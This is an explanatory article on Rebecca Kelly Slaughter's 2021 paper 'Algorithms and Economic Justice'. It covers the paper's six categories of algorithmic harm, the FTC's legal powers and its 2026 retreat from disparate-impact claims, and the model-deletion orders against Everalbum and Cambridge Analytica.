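# Rebecca Kelly Slaughter's "Algorithms and Economic Justice" and the FTC's Model-Deletion Orders

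## The paper and the six harms it describes

*Algorithms and Economic Justice* (2021), by Rebecca Kelly Slaughter with Janice Kopec and Mohamad Batal, is a 59-page paper on the harm that automated decisions can do to consumers and what the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could do about it. Slaughter was then an FTC commissioner, Kopec was an attorney advisor in her office, and Batal was a paralegal there. The paper sorts the harms into six kinds and then goes through the agency's legal powers. Much of the later attention has gone to one paragraph supporting "algorithmic disgorgement", an order that forces a company to destroy models built on illegally obtained data.

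The FTC is a civil law-enforcement agency that protects consumers from unfair or deceptive business practices and promotes competition. Up to five commissioners vote on its cases. Slaughter had been a commissioner since 2018 and had served as acting chair earlier in 2021. She wrote the paper in her own name, not on behalf of the Commission.

Four terms come up throughout:

- A model is the trained system that results from fitting a learning algorithm to data. Deleting the data afterwards does not delete the model.
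- Deception, under section 5 of the FTC Act, means misleading consumers on something that matters to their choices, for example by breaking a privacy promise.
- Unfairness, under the same section, means causing substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh.
- A consent order is a binding order that a company accepts in a settlement, usually without admitting wrongdoing.

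### Origin and thesis

The paper grew out of a talk, also titled *Algorithms and Economic Justice*, that Slaughter gave at the UCLA School of Law on January 24, 2020. She listed four causes of bad algorithmic outcomes: faulty inputs, faulty conclusions, failure to test and proxy discrimination. Much of the paper's case material was already in the talk. The 2021 paper added surveillance capitalism and threats to competition, which extended the subject beyond discrimination to the business model of online platforms and to antitrust law. Yale Law School's Information Society Project and the Yale Journal of Law and Technology published the paper jointly, in a series of white papers supported by the software company Immuta.

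Slaughter argues that most of these harms are old, but that algorithms make them worse. Software can spread an injustice across millions of decisions and also hide it, because few people can inspect the model and many assume that a calculation cannot be prejudiced. In the speech, Slaughter used "Because AI" to name the argument that a practice is beyond scrutiny, or beyond repair, simply because a machine is involved, and she rejected both claims. She also granted that algorithms could reduce the bias in human decisions and extend credit or medical care to more people. Her case for using the FTC is that its existing experience should apply if the flaws resemble ones it has met before.

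The evidence is that of 2021, before chatbots came into wide use. It concerns systems that score, rank, recommend and set prices.

### Three flaws in design

The paper first describes faulty inputs. A model reproduces the patterns in its training data, including those that reflect past prejudice or an unrepresentative sample. Amazon's engineers trained a hiring tool on résumés from the company's applicants, most of whom were men. The tool systematically disadvantaged women. The engineers could not remove the pattern, and Amazon abandoned the project before using the tool. The example therefore shows how the flaw arises, but it is not evidence that any applicant lost a job because of it.

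When the pandemic closed exam halls in 2020, the International Baccalaureate, a diploma program for high-school students, calculated scores from inputs that included teachers' estimates and the past results of each student's school. A gifted student at a weak school was therefore marked down because earlier students had done poorly. Some students reportedly lost scholarships or university places. The British government replaced its A-level exams with scores based on similar inputs, but withdrew the scores after protests.

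Faulty conclusions arise when an algorithm draws unsound inferences from data that may themselves be sound. Slaughter and colleagues' main example is emotion recognition, software marketed as able to read a person's state of mind from the face, voice or gait. Some vendors sell such tools to employers. One company claimed to profile more than sixty personality traits, including "adventurous" and "cultured", from a 30-second video. Slaughter and colleagues counter such claims with a 2019 review in which the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues examined more than a thousand studies. The review found that people express the same emotion differently across cultures and situations, and that a scowl often means something other than anger. If facial expressions do not reliably indicate emotion, a better model will not be able to read emotion from them. Such tools may also mark down applicants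 with disabilities, whose expressions and speech can differ from those of a company's other applicants. The problem is familiar to the FTC, because sellers have always needed evidence for claims that their products work.

The third flaw is failure to test, which the paper illustrates with its strongest study. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a commercial tool that health systems use to pick out patients with complex needs for extra care. They had the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one academic hospital, where anyone above the 97th percentile of predicted risk automatically qualified for the program. The developers had left race out of the data, but they had trained the model to predict medical costs and treated cost as a measure of need. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions,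 Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients, partly because they face more obstacles to getting care. The model therefore understated how sick Black patients were relative to White patients, even when it predicted costs accurately. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, and White patients had 3.8.

To measure the effect on the program, the researchers simulated a fairer ranking by replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients being exchanged were equally ill. The Black share of those who qualified rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. This is the basis for the claim that the bias had cut the number of Black patients flagged for extra care by more than half.

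Slaughter and colleagues think that early and continued testing of outcomes might have caught this bias years sooner, but that depends on the test. When Obermeyer and colleagues compared predicted costs with actual costs, the tool looked nearly unbiased. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. A developer who had checked costs by race would have passed the tool. The bias appeared only when the researchers compared scores with illness, which the model had never been trained to predict.

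"Algorithms and Economic Justice" says the manufacturer worked with the researchers, "ultimately reducing bias by 84 percent", but that figure comes from an experiment. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. With a new target that combined health and cost, the excess fell to 7,758. The researchers hoped to include the improvement in a later version of the product, and did not report that it was already in use.

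In a similar but smaller case, a reporter found in 2016 that LinkedIn searches for some common women's names suggested a man's name ("Stephan Williams" for "Stephanie Williams"), while searches for the 100 most common men's names never suggested a woman's. The company first denied any bias. An executive later conceded it and explained that LinkedIn had not tracked gender, so it could not check its results for bias. In both cases the developers had left out the protected trait.

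### Three harms to society

The other half of the list concerns what algorithms do across a market, even when the individual system works as its owner intends.

Proxy discrimination means using apparently neutral facts, such as a postcode or a person's "likes", that stand in for a protected trait such as race. The clearest measurement in the paper comes from a 2019 study of Facebook by Muhammad Ali and colleagues. They placed three job advertisements and specified an identical audience for each. Facebook's delivery system, which favors the users it predicts will respond, then produced these audiences:

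| Job advertised | Audience that saw the advertisement |
|---|---|
| Lumber industry | 72% White, 90% male |
| Supermarket cashier | 85% female |
| Taxi driver | 75% Black |

The advertisers had not asked for this skew, which arose after they had made their choices. People who never see a job advertisement also have no reason to complain about it. The US housing department had charged Facebook with discrimination over a related tool, "Lookalike Audiences", which found users who resembled an advertiser's existing customers. Slaughter and colleagues argue that companies should be liable for proxy discrimination that has a disparate impact (a disproportionate effect on a protected group), whether or not anyone intended it, partly because a company that means to discriminate could otherwise hide its intent behind an opaque model.

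Slaughter calls the next harm "surveillance capitalism," the scholar Shoshana Zuboff's term for a business model in which companies collect data on people to hold their attention, sell that attention to advertisers, and gather more data while they watch. Children are her main example. A 2020 study by Kostantinos Papadamou and colleagues found that a toddler who starts from harmless YouTube videos and browses at random is likely to come upon disturbing ones, some of which show well-known cartoon characters in violent or lewd scenes. YouTube had removed only about a fifth of the disturbing videos that the researchers identified by hand.

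In September 2019, the FTC settled a case against Google and YouTube over the use of children's data for targeted advertising. The settlement requires uploaders to state whether each new video is meant for children, and requires YouTube to turn off targeted advertising on those that are. Slaughter voted against it as a commissioner. Targeted advertising pays better than other advertising, so both the uploader and YouTube stand to gain from a false label, and the order did not require YouTube to look for false labels. She compared the order to a fence with only three sides. YouTube later announced that it would use machine learning to find mislabeled videos. In the paper, she replies that the company can weaken or end this voluntary measure at any time, and that the public would not know.

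Her objection concerned advertising and data collection, on which Congress had passed a specific law. Recommending disturbing videos is a different harm, and perfect labels alone would not stop it. The paper puts both under one heading, although the FTC had a much clearer legal basis for acting on the first.

Slaughter and her colleagues give threats to competition the briefest treatment of the six harms and say that a full account is beyond their scope. They begin with collusion. In 2015 the US Justice Department charged poster sellers on Amazon's marketplace with price-fixing because they had agreed on prices and then used pricing software to carry out the agreement. Tacit collusion, in which firms keep prices high without any agreement, is harder to address under the law. One study of German gasoline markets with two stations found that prices rose when both adopted pricing algorithms.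 In theory, however, algorithms can also undermine collusion, because better forecasts of demand increase each firm's temptation to undercut the other when demand is high. The paper leaves open whether enforcers have brought few such cases because the conduct is rare or because it is hard to detect.

Sellers can personalize prices without colluding. In 2015 the recruitment site ZipRecruiter replaced a flat $99 fee with prices based on what each customer disclosed in a survey, and profits were 84 percent higher than under the flat price. Most customers paid less than before. Slaughter worries about a later stage, when sellers can estimate the most that each person would pay and charge exactly that. Her last concern is data as a barrier to entry. A company with many users has more data to train its models, the better models attract more users, and a newcomer may never collect enough data to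 compete.

### The mortgage example

Home loans involve several of these problems, and the harm can be measured in dollars. The paper takes its figures from Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2019), in *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*. Discrimination is hard to separate from differences in risk, so the researchers studied loans guaranteed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that back most standard US mortgages. These companies bear the risk of default and charge for it according to a fixed grid of credit scores and loan-to-value ratios. The researchers reasoned that if two borrowers in the same cell of the grid pay different interest rates, credit risk cannot explain the difference.

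Within the cells, Black and Latino borrowers paid 7.9 basis points more on loans to buy a home. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so the extra interest on a $300,000 balance is $237 a year. The gap was 5.3 basis points, or $159 a year, at fintech lenders, which take applications online and price them by algorithm. That is $78 less, but still two-thirds of the larger gap. For refinancing, the gaps were 3.6 and 2.0 basis points, or $108 and $60. Averaged over both kinds of loan, this is the 40 percent reduction that Slaughter and colleagues report. They attribute the larger figures to face-to-face lenders, but in the study's tables those figures cover all lenders, including fintech companies.

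Under fair-lending law, a lender cannot defend a racial gap in prices by showing that a competitor's is larger. Such a gap can also arise without prejudice. Bartlett and colleagues suggest that an algorithm built to maximize profit would identify borrowers or neighborhoods that shop around less and quote them higher prices. If those borrowers are more often Black or Latino, the algorithm produces a racial gap in prices even if its data doesn't include race.

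The study's comparison of traditional and fintech lenders has not held up well. In a draft, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2018) found that both charged minority borrowers about 8 basis points more on purchase loans. The 40 percent advantage for fintech lenders appeared in the 2019 version. The published article, *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022), no longer found that advantage for loans backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, where the gaps at fintech lenders were similar to those elsewhere. Fintech lenders did better only on some loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration. The estimated yearly cost to minority borrowers was $765 million in the 2019 version and over $450 million in the published article. Slaughter had cited the study for both "the promise and residual peril" of algorithmic lending, and the revision weakens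 the evidence for the promise.

Bhutta and Hizmo had already raised a more basic challenge in *Do Minorities Pay More for Mortgages?* (2020), a Federal Reserve study that came out before the paper. They looked at interest rates and at discount points, which a borrower pays at the start in return for a lower rate. They also found racial gaps in interest rates, but differences in points offset them, and lenders offered White and minority borrowers the same schedule of rates and points. Minority borrowers tended to choose a different combination from that schedule, perhaps because they had less cash. Bartlett and colleagues had no direct data on points in their 2019 study, so they tested this explanation indirectly, on borrowers who had probably spent all their cash on the down payment. The gap there was slightly larger, at 8.7 basis points. But because Bhutta and Hizmo observed points directly,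 the $237 is more reliable as a measure of extra interest than as a measure of discrimination.

### Where the categories overlap

Slaughter and colleagues call their six categories a working framework for matching enforcement tools to common problems. They do not claim that the categories are complete or separate, and they add that the design flaws often lead to the wider harms.

The health-care tool shows how much the six categories overlap. The paper discusses it at length under failure to test and returns to it under proxy discrimination. The second label fits less well, because the paper defines proxy discrimination as using a neutral variable in place of a protected trait. In the health-care tool, cost took the place of medical need, and the harm arose because the error in that substitution differed by race. The case would also fit under faulty inputs, since Obermeyer and colleagues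 proposed changing the data, specifically the outcome that the model learns to predict. Because one system can fall under three of the six headings, a count of cases by category would mean little.

Most of the discrimination cases in the paper mainly or only harm disadvantaged groups, but price-fixing and the concentration of data can hurt any buyer. Slaughter writes that Black Americans and other communities of color "often" feel the harms most. *Algorithmic Decisions and Their Human Consequences*, a November 2021 summary in The Regulatory Review, went further and incorrectly described every harm on the list as falling mainly or only on disadvantaged groups.

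In the UCLA speech, Slaughter had also sorted the harms by what happens to the person. Someone may be denied a benefit, like the patients who missed out on extra care, shut out of an opportunity, like the Facebook users who never saw the lumber job, or targeted for higher prices and worse terms, as the mortgage study alleged. This grouping leaves out most of what the paper later added on attention and competition, but it is more closely tied to the injury consumers suffered, which an unfairness case has to identify. The paper's six categories are more useful for deciding what a company should have to change.

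## The legal powers the paper wanted the FTC to use

Civil rights laws already ban discrimination in health care, employment, housing and credit, whether or not a machine makes the decision. Slaughter and colleagues start with those laws but note that some agencies, including the FTC, have little direct authority over civil rights, and that an opaque model makes discrimination harder to prove. They therefore review the powers the FTC does have, which are the general ban in section 5, three narrower statutes, and the powers to study an industry and write rules.

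### Deception and unproven claims

The least disputed proposal is for the FTC to use its authority over deceptive practices to challenge unproven claims, such as the claim that software can predict which job candidates will succeed. The FTC still brings such cases. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the Commission cites recent actions over misleading claims about what AI products can do.

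A company that makes no promises about its model and quietly turns people away may not have deceived anyone. Slaughter proposed using the FTC's authority over unfair practices in such cases.

### Unfairness and discrimination

Slaughter wanted the FTC to be "aggressive" in using its unfairness authority against conduct that harms consumers because of their protected status. She admitted that this authority was an imperfect tool, because in a case about unequal outcomes the FTC would also have to show that consumers could not reasonably avoid the harm and that the conduct's benefits did not outweigh it.

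Suppose an online retailer offers free same-day delivery only in postcodes where its model predicts high spending. The model does not use race, but the postcodes left out are mostly Black. Federal laws on housing, employment and credit do not apply. Customers in those areas pay, say, $6 for a service that others get free. The FTC can count small losses like this as a substantial injury when they affect many people.

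Whether customers could avoid the injury depends on how the FTC describes it. Customers cannot change the model's prediction and probably do not know the model exists. The retailer would answer that customers saw the fee before paying and could have shopped elsewhere. To succeed, the FTC would have to argue that the injury is the unequal treatment, and not just the fee, because customers cannot see that treatment.

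The benefits are even harder to assess, because the retailer would point to lower costs and faster delivery in the areas it serves, and there is no formula for weighing those gains against a racial disparity. Disparate-impact law under the Fair Housing Act avoids this weighing by proceeding in steps. The plaintiff shows that a neutral policy causes a disparity, the defendant shows a legitimate need for the policy, and the plaintiff then has to show that a less discriminatory policy would meet that need. Under the unfairness test, the FTC could find the delivery model unlawful even if no better one existed, or lose the case even if a fairer one would have cost only slightly more.

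The FTC first tried the theory in October 2022, against the car dealer Passport Automotive. Passport added a standard markup of two percentage points to the loans it arranged, but employees could reduce or waive it for certain reasons. According to the complaint, Black customers paid on average $291 more in interest than similar White customers, and Latino customers $235 more. The Commission charged this both as credit discrimination and as an unfair practice. Kelley Drye's *Update on Discrimination and Unfairness*, another law firm's commentary, suggests that the majority saw an ideal opportunity to bring a claim it had promised. Because the disparity came from employees' discretion, the case did not test how unfairness would apply to a model.

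Phillips (2022), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Noah Joshua Phillips*, made the main case against the new unfairness count. Phillips, a Republican commissioner, supported the credit-discrimination charge but thought the unfairness charge covered no additional conduct and provided no additional remedy. He argued that when Congress means to ban discrimination, it uses the word "discriminate" and names the protected groups and the areas of life covered, none of which Section 5 does. In his view, Congress had deliberately left the "gaps" that unfairness was supposed to fill. He also accused the majority of treating the disparity as if it were the business practice. A markup policy may have benefits to weigh, but it is difficult to imagine any benefit of a racial gap itself.

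Two later Republican commissioners took the same position in 2024, in a case against another car dealer, Coulter Motor Company. *Dissenting and Concurring Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (Holyoak, 2024) objected to turning a consumer-protection power into a general civil rights power without authorization from Congress. Andrew Ferguson, who later became chairman, mocked the idea that Congress had passed the broadest antidiscrimination law in American history in 1938 and nobody had noticed until 2022.

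The reply is that Congress wrote section 5 in general terms so that the FTC could deal with practices the statute didn't list. Losing money or an opportunity because of race is still an injury, and the statutory test makes no exception for it. The test would also rule out some of the lawsuits Phillips warned about. He said the FTC could sue a music service for recommending more male artists than female ones, but the agency would struggle to show that a listener had suffered substantial injury.

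In 2023, a federal court in Texas ruled against the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) in a case over similar wording. According to *Texas Court Puts Hold on CFPB's Use of Unfairness Authority*, the court accepted that "unfair" could plausibly cover discrimination, including disparate impact, but ruled against the bureau because so large a power needs clearer words from Congress. No court has ruled on the FTC's own version, since the companies settled. The objection is strongest against liability for unintended disparities. It is weaker where a business deliberately excludes people by race, because that practice is easy to identify and has little justification.

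The Commission gave up both kinds of claim under section 5 in its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and "Unfair Discrimination" Claims*, which adopted the dissenters' reading. Cooley's *FTC Is Latest Federal Agency to End Disparate Impact Claims* dates the change to August 7, 2026. The vote was 2-0, and the Commission also modified obligations in the Passport settlement and two others. Consumer Finance Monitor considers the end of all section 5 discrimination claims particularly noteworthy because it reverses the agency's earlier position. The policy does not bind the Commission, so a later majority could return to the theory, but it would still face the Texas court's reasoning.

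The change still allows some unfairness cases about biased algorithms. In its 2023 case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, the FTC challenged the company's failure to take reasonable precautions with facial recognition and did not need a separate discrimination count.

### Testing credit decisions for bias

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) gives the FTC express power over credit discrimination. It bans discrimination based on race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age. It also protects people who receive public assistance or exercise their rights under consumer credit law.

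The act's implementing rule, Regulation B, generally forbids lenders to ask about race or sex, on the theory that a lender who does not know cannot discriminate. Another rule requires mortgage lenders to collect this data, which the mortgage studies described earlier relied on. A company that makes car loans or issues credit cards usually has no comparable data, so its model can produce a racial gap through proxies without anyone at the company noticing.

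Regulation B has an exception that lets a lender collect demographic data for a "self-test", an inquiry that the lender designs and uses specifically to check its compliance with the act. Slaughter and her colleagues found that "vanishingly few" lenders did so. They suspected that lenders feared creating evidence against themselves. Many lenders instead estimate race from surnames and addresses, using a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding.

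Slaughter proposed that the FTC encourage lenders outside mortgages to collect data on most borrowers and test their models with it. She wanted enforcers to treat testing, and changes made in response, as strong evidence of good faith, and a failure to test as indifference. A lender would have to show that it was not also using the data for marketing or other forbidden purposes. The proposal was among the paper's most practical because it required no new law, but it offered a lender only a better reputation with the enforcer. A test that revealed a large gap could still alert the lender to a violation.

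The proposal also assumed that an unintended gap could break the law. Federal agencies have since abandoned that view:

- In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to "deprioritize" enforcement based on disparate impact and to eliminate such liability as far as possible.
- In April 2026 the CFPB published a final rule removing the "effects test" from Regulation B and stating that the act does not recognize it. Consumer advocates called this a historic retreat, according to American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.
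- In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the act prohibits only intentional discrimination.
- The FTC's August 2026 policy ended its own disparate-impact claims under the act.

The legal argument depends on a 2015 Supreme Court decision about housing. The Court allowed disparate-impact claims where a statute refers to the consequences of an action as well as the actor's state of mind. The Fair Housing Act does so when it bans conduct that would "otherwise make unavailable" a home. ECOA, which has no such phrase, forbids a lender to "discriminate against any applicant" on a protected basis, and the FTC reads this wording as requiring intent.

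Free Press' *The FTC Has Joined the Trump Administration's War on Racial Justice*, however, argues that the act does empower the agency to bring such claims. Some district courts have accepted them, although no appeals court has. Even Phillips wrote in 2022 that he knew of no court that had rejected them, and Ferguson supported one in 2024 because of past practice, though he stated his doubts. The FTC now dismisses the old Regulation B because courts no longer defer to agencies' readings of statutes, but for the same reason, courts need not accept the new version either.

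The policy's immediate effect is to give lenders less reason to test for disparities. Federal agencies will not pursue unintended disparities, and if compliance no longer includes outcomes, it is less clear how much outcome testing the self-test exception allows. Testing still has some legal use because a disparity can point to intentional discrimination, which the FTC says it will continue to prosecute. Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and Unfair Discrimination Enforcement* (2026) therefore warns businesses not to treat the policy as a general safe harbor.

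The FTC also calls the surname method unreliable, citing criticism of its high error rates for minorities. Slaughter's proposal would have reduced that problem by replacing guesses with data that borrowers supplied. But the Commission objects more fundamentally to judging lenders by racial outcomes at all. It argues that a company can avoid such liability only by balancing outcomes by race, which it says is itself discrimination. Slaughter took the opposite view, arguing that lenders cannot correct a disparity if they choose not to look for it.

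### Credit reports, children's data and industry studies

The Fair Credit Reporting Act covers companies that compile reports used for decisions on credit, jobs, insurance and housing. These companies must follow reasonable procedures to make the reports as accurate as possible, and the FTC has enforced this duty against companies that screen tenants automatically. A landlord who rejects an applicant because of a report must send an "adverse action notice", which tells the applicant about the right to see the information and dispute errors.

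A notice may help someone whose report contains another person's eviction. It is much less useful when the data are correct but the model is biased, because each applicant sees only their own denial. Slaughter and colleagues suggested wider reporting on errors, complaints and the rate of adverse notices to make patterns visible. They also wanted research on whether such notices can explain a complex model's decision.

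The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) lets the FTC write rules on children's data, including rules against pressing children to disclose more than necessary. The agency was reviewing its COPPA rule when the paper appeared. The revised rule, completed in 2025, requires companies to get separate parental consent before disclosing a child's data to third parties for purposes such as targeted advertising. The FTC's *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026) lists children's online safety among the agency's priorities, so this part of Slaughter's agenda has had support from both parties.

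Section 6(b) of the FTC Act allows the agency to order companies to answer detailed questions about their business, even without accusing them of anything. Because this power is useful for studying problems that outsiders cannot observe, Slaughter wanted the FTC to conduct more such studies of algorithms and to have more technologists on staff to conduct them. In July 2024 the FTC ordered eight companies to explain products that use personal data to set individual prices, a practice she had worried about in 2021. Staff published early findings in January 2025.

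The issue came up again in 2026, when a petition asked the FTC for a rule requiring companies to disclose when they use AI for commercial profiling and "price manipulation" (PolicyRisk, 2026). The agency took comments until February 23 before deciding whether to grant the petition. With disclosure, shoppers would know that a price was personalized, but not necessarily whether someone else had paid less.

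### Rules and legislation

A rule under section 18 of the FTC Act would set out in advance what the law requires of every company, whereas a case addresses one company after the harm has happened. Companies that break such a rule can face civil penalties. Slaughter wanted a rule based on transparency, fairness and accountability, with accountability including regular audits and redress for people wronged by a system.

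Writing such a rule is slow. Congress confirmed the FTC's power in 1975 but added steps that most agencies do not face. The Commission must have reason to believe that the practice is prevalent, publish an advance notice and take comments, notify Congress, and hold informal hearings on disputed facts. It began more than a dozen rulemakings in the first five years, then largely stopped. In July 2021 the new Democratic majority removed extra steps that the agency had imposed on itself, but those required by statute remained.

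In August 2022 the Commission issued an advance notice on "commercial surveillance" and data security, which included questions on algorithmic discrimination. It published no proposed rule before the Democratic majority ended in January 2025. The reading of section 5 adopted in 2026 makes a revival harder. Slaughter and colleagues acknowledged that a rule cannot ban what the FTC could not already challenge in a case, so if section 5 does not cover discrimination, a section 18 rule cannot either. Requirements to disclose the use of an algorithm have a better chance, since the FTC could connect them to deception.

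Congress could remove that limit, and the paper supported two bills. The Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019 would have required companies to assess automated systems for accuracy, bias, privacy and security, and to correct the problems they found. The Consumer Online Privacy Rights Act, also from 2019, would have barred certain discriminatory uses of personal data. Neither passed in the Congress where it was introduced. Slaughter also expected states to experiment, and the FTC later took the opposite side from her in the argument over one of those experiments, in Colorado.

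### The 2026 draft on AI accuracy

Colorado's original AI law required companies to guard against algorithmic discrimination, including disparate impact. Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that the state had already repealed that version when the FTC singled it out. The FTC has similar objections to the revised law, which it says could make AI companies liable for discriminatory outcomes their customers cause.

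The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a draft published for comment on July 7, applies the law of deception to this situation. Its premise, according to Arnold & Porter, is that AI companies have led users to expect output that faithfully serves the users' own goals. A company that secretly steers the output toward another goal, such as an ideological one, may therefore deceive them. Errors caused by technical limits do not count as deception. A company can avoid liability by disclosing the steering, but a disclosure "buried in terms of service" may not be enough.

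The FTC (2026) argues that complying with state law would be no defense, because federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it. It also says that Colorado appears to coerce companies into altering outputs for ideological ends. A December 2025 executive order had directed the agency to address such state laws.

Civil rights groups, consumer lawyers and free-speech advocates oppose the draft. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *AI Policy Statement, Matter No. P264200* (2026), a comment joined by eight other organizations, urges the Commission to withdraw it. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* disputes that correcting bias makes a system less accurate.

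In *The Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and EFF argue that the First Amendment protects developers' choices about what a model should say, and that the FTC cannot use section 5 to displace state AI laws. They say "accuracy" has a clear meaning for a diagnostic tool, a much less clear one for ranking job applicants, and none for a chatbot's behavior as a whole. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) compares the proposed statement to the agency's 1978 plan to limit advertising of sugary food to children, after which Congress cut the agency's powers. Arnold & Porter expects the FTC to answer the free speech objection by saying it would be policing misleading commercial claims, which the Constitution does not protect.

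"Algorithms and Economic Justice" and the draft would use the same power for nearly opposite ends, but they do not conflict in every case. Changing what the health-care tool predicted reduced its racial bias and also served the hospitals' own goal better, so the draft gives no reason to object. But a hiring tool's developer might secretly lower some applicants' predicted performance scores to equalize the share selected from each group. An employer who had asked for the best predictions would not be getting them, and the draft would treat that as possible deception. If the developer clearly told the employer about the change, the deception claim would largely disappear, and Slaughter's principle of transparency would call for the same disclosure.

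## The Everalbum order and the case for and against deleting models

Slaughter's best-known proposal takes up one paragraph and four footnotes. Slaughter and colleagues argue that a company that collects data illegally should not profit from the data or from any algorithm it develops with them. An order to delete only the data could leave the company with the more valuable product, the trained model. Slaughter tells companies tempted to train models on illicit data that doing so is "Not worth it." Her main example is an FTC order against Everalbum, a California photo-app company.

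### The Ever photo app

Everalbum's app, Ever, stored people's photos and videos on the company's servers and sorted them into albums. About 12 million people installed it. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, in February 2017 the company added "Friends," a feature that used face recognition to group photos by the people in them. Everalbum switched it on for every mobile user and gave them no way to turn it off. In May 2018 it began asking users in Texas, Illinois, Washington and the European Union for permission, and kept face recognition off unless they agreed. Users elsewhere did not get that choice until April 2019. About a quarter of the roughly 300,000 people who answered said no.

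The FTC charged Everalbum with deceiving users in two ways. From July 2018, a help page implied that face recognition ran only if the user had turned it on, which was false for most users until April 2019. Everalbum also told users that deactivating an account would delete their photos and videos, but it kept them all until at least October 2019. About 36,000 people had deactivated their accounts since January 2017.

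Meanwhile, Everalbum was developing its own face recognition technology, which it sold to other businesses under the name Paravision for uses such as security and payments. On four occasions it combined faces from Ever users' photos with public datasets to improve the technology:

| Dataset | Ever users left out | Resulting technology |
|---|---|---|
| Fall 2017 | No group by location or consent | Discarded after testing |
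| April 2018 | Apparent US and EU residents | Discarded after testing |
| June 2018 | Apparent residents of Illinois, Texas, Washington and the EU | Submitted to a federal agency for accuracy tests |
| August 2019 | Anyone who had not agreed to face recognition | Used in Ever and sold through Paravision |

Neither charge was about this training. Everalbum compiled none of the four datasets while the help page was false, and it left photos from deactivated accounts out of all of them. The last dataset could have included photos uploaded during the deception, but only from users who had since agreed to face recognition. Their agreement was narrow, because the pop-up mentioned albums of "you and your friends" and not software for sale to businesses. The FTC might have charged the undisclosed training as a separate violation, but it did not. The case therefore fits Slaughter's premise less closely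 than her paragraph suggests.

### What Everalbum had to delete

The FTC proposed the settlement in January 2021 and made it final in May. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* required the company to delete:

- within 30 days, the photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts
- within 90 days, all face embeddings (numerical descriptions of faces) from users who had not expressly consented to their creation
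- within 90 days, any models or algorithms developed "in whole or in part" with biometric information from Ever users, including their photos.

The company had to confirm each deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. It could keep material that the law required it to preserve, such as evidence in a pending lawsuit. The rule on models made no exception for users who had agreed to face recognition, so the company also had to delete any model that used only their photos.

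Everalbum paid no penalty. In *Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra*, Chopra (2021), a Democratic commissioner, called this "unfortunate" but welcomed the requirement that the company "forfeit the fruits of its deception". He described the order as a course correction from 2019, when the Commission let Google, YouTube and Facebook keep technology that they had improved with illegally obtained data. He said the FTC could not seek a penalty for a first offense of this kind because it had no section 18 rule. Each later violation of the order could cost Everalbum up to $43,280, according to the FTC.

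The company said the order "reflects a change that has already taken place", according to Biometric Update's *FTC declares facial recognition surveillance tech dangerous, warns against federal privacy pre-emption*. It had closed Ever in 2020 and that September released a new model that did not use Ever users' data. In its 2022 compliance report, Paravision, as the whole company was now called, wrote that it trained its technology on images from public datasets, from employees who had consented in writing, and from foreign suppliers contractually required to obtain consent.

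The order required Paravision to delete older models but left its current product on sale. This is some evidence that a company can survive model deletion, but weaker evidence that deletion deters anyone, since Paravision had replaced its model before the FTC announced the settlement.

### The Cambridge Analytica precedent

The FTC first ordered a company to destroy algorithms in November 2019, in its case against the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica. In *Opinion of the Commission*, Phillips wrote that the firm and a researcher, Aleksandr Kogan, used a survey app that asked people for access to their Facebook profiles. Users were told that the app would not download their names or other identifying information, but it collected their Facebook IDs. About 250,000 to 270,000 people in the United States gave it access, and it also obtained data on 50 to 65 million of their Facebook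 friends.

Kogan used the participants' survey answers and "likes" to train an algorithm that predicted personality from likes alone. He could then score the participants' friends, who had never taken the survey, and match the scores to voter records. Here the deception was closely connected to the algorithm, because Kogan needed the participants' data to train it, and the firm had added the false promise after finding that half of them refused access.

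The FTC's *Final Order* required Cambridge Analytica to delete the data and any work product derived from them, "including any algorithms or equations", within ten days of the order taking effect. It is a weak legal precedent, however. The company had filed for bankruptcy in 2018 and never answered the complaint, so nobody argued against the remedy. Phillips, the commissioner who later dissented in the Passport case, described the deletion clause in one sentence and did not defend it separately.

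### The FTC's authority

No statute mentions model deletion. Slaughter bases the remedy on the Commission's power to order relief "reasonably tailored to the violation of the law", and cites two court decisions. In *FTC v. Ruberoid* (1952), the Supreme Court said the agency could "close all roads to the prohibited goal" and need not limit an order to the exact method the company had used. In *Telebrands v. FTC* (2006), an appeals court accepted that an order may cover more than the unlawful conduct.

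Both decisions concerned limits on a company's future conduct. Ruberoid, a roofing manufacturer, had charged competing customers different prices, and Telebrands had made false claims for an electronic exercise belt. Neither company had to destroy a valuable asset. The decisions therefore support banning the use of a model more directly than they support destroying it, though the practical difference may be small.

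In April 2021, four months before the paper appeared, the Supreme Court limited the FTC's power to recover money. It held in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the agency seek injunctions, does not allow courts to order disgorgement or restitution. Slaughter does not mention the decision in her paragraph on "algorithmic disgorgement."

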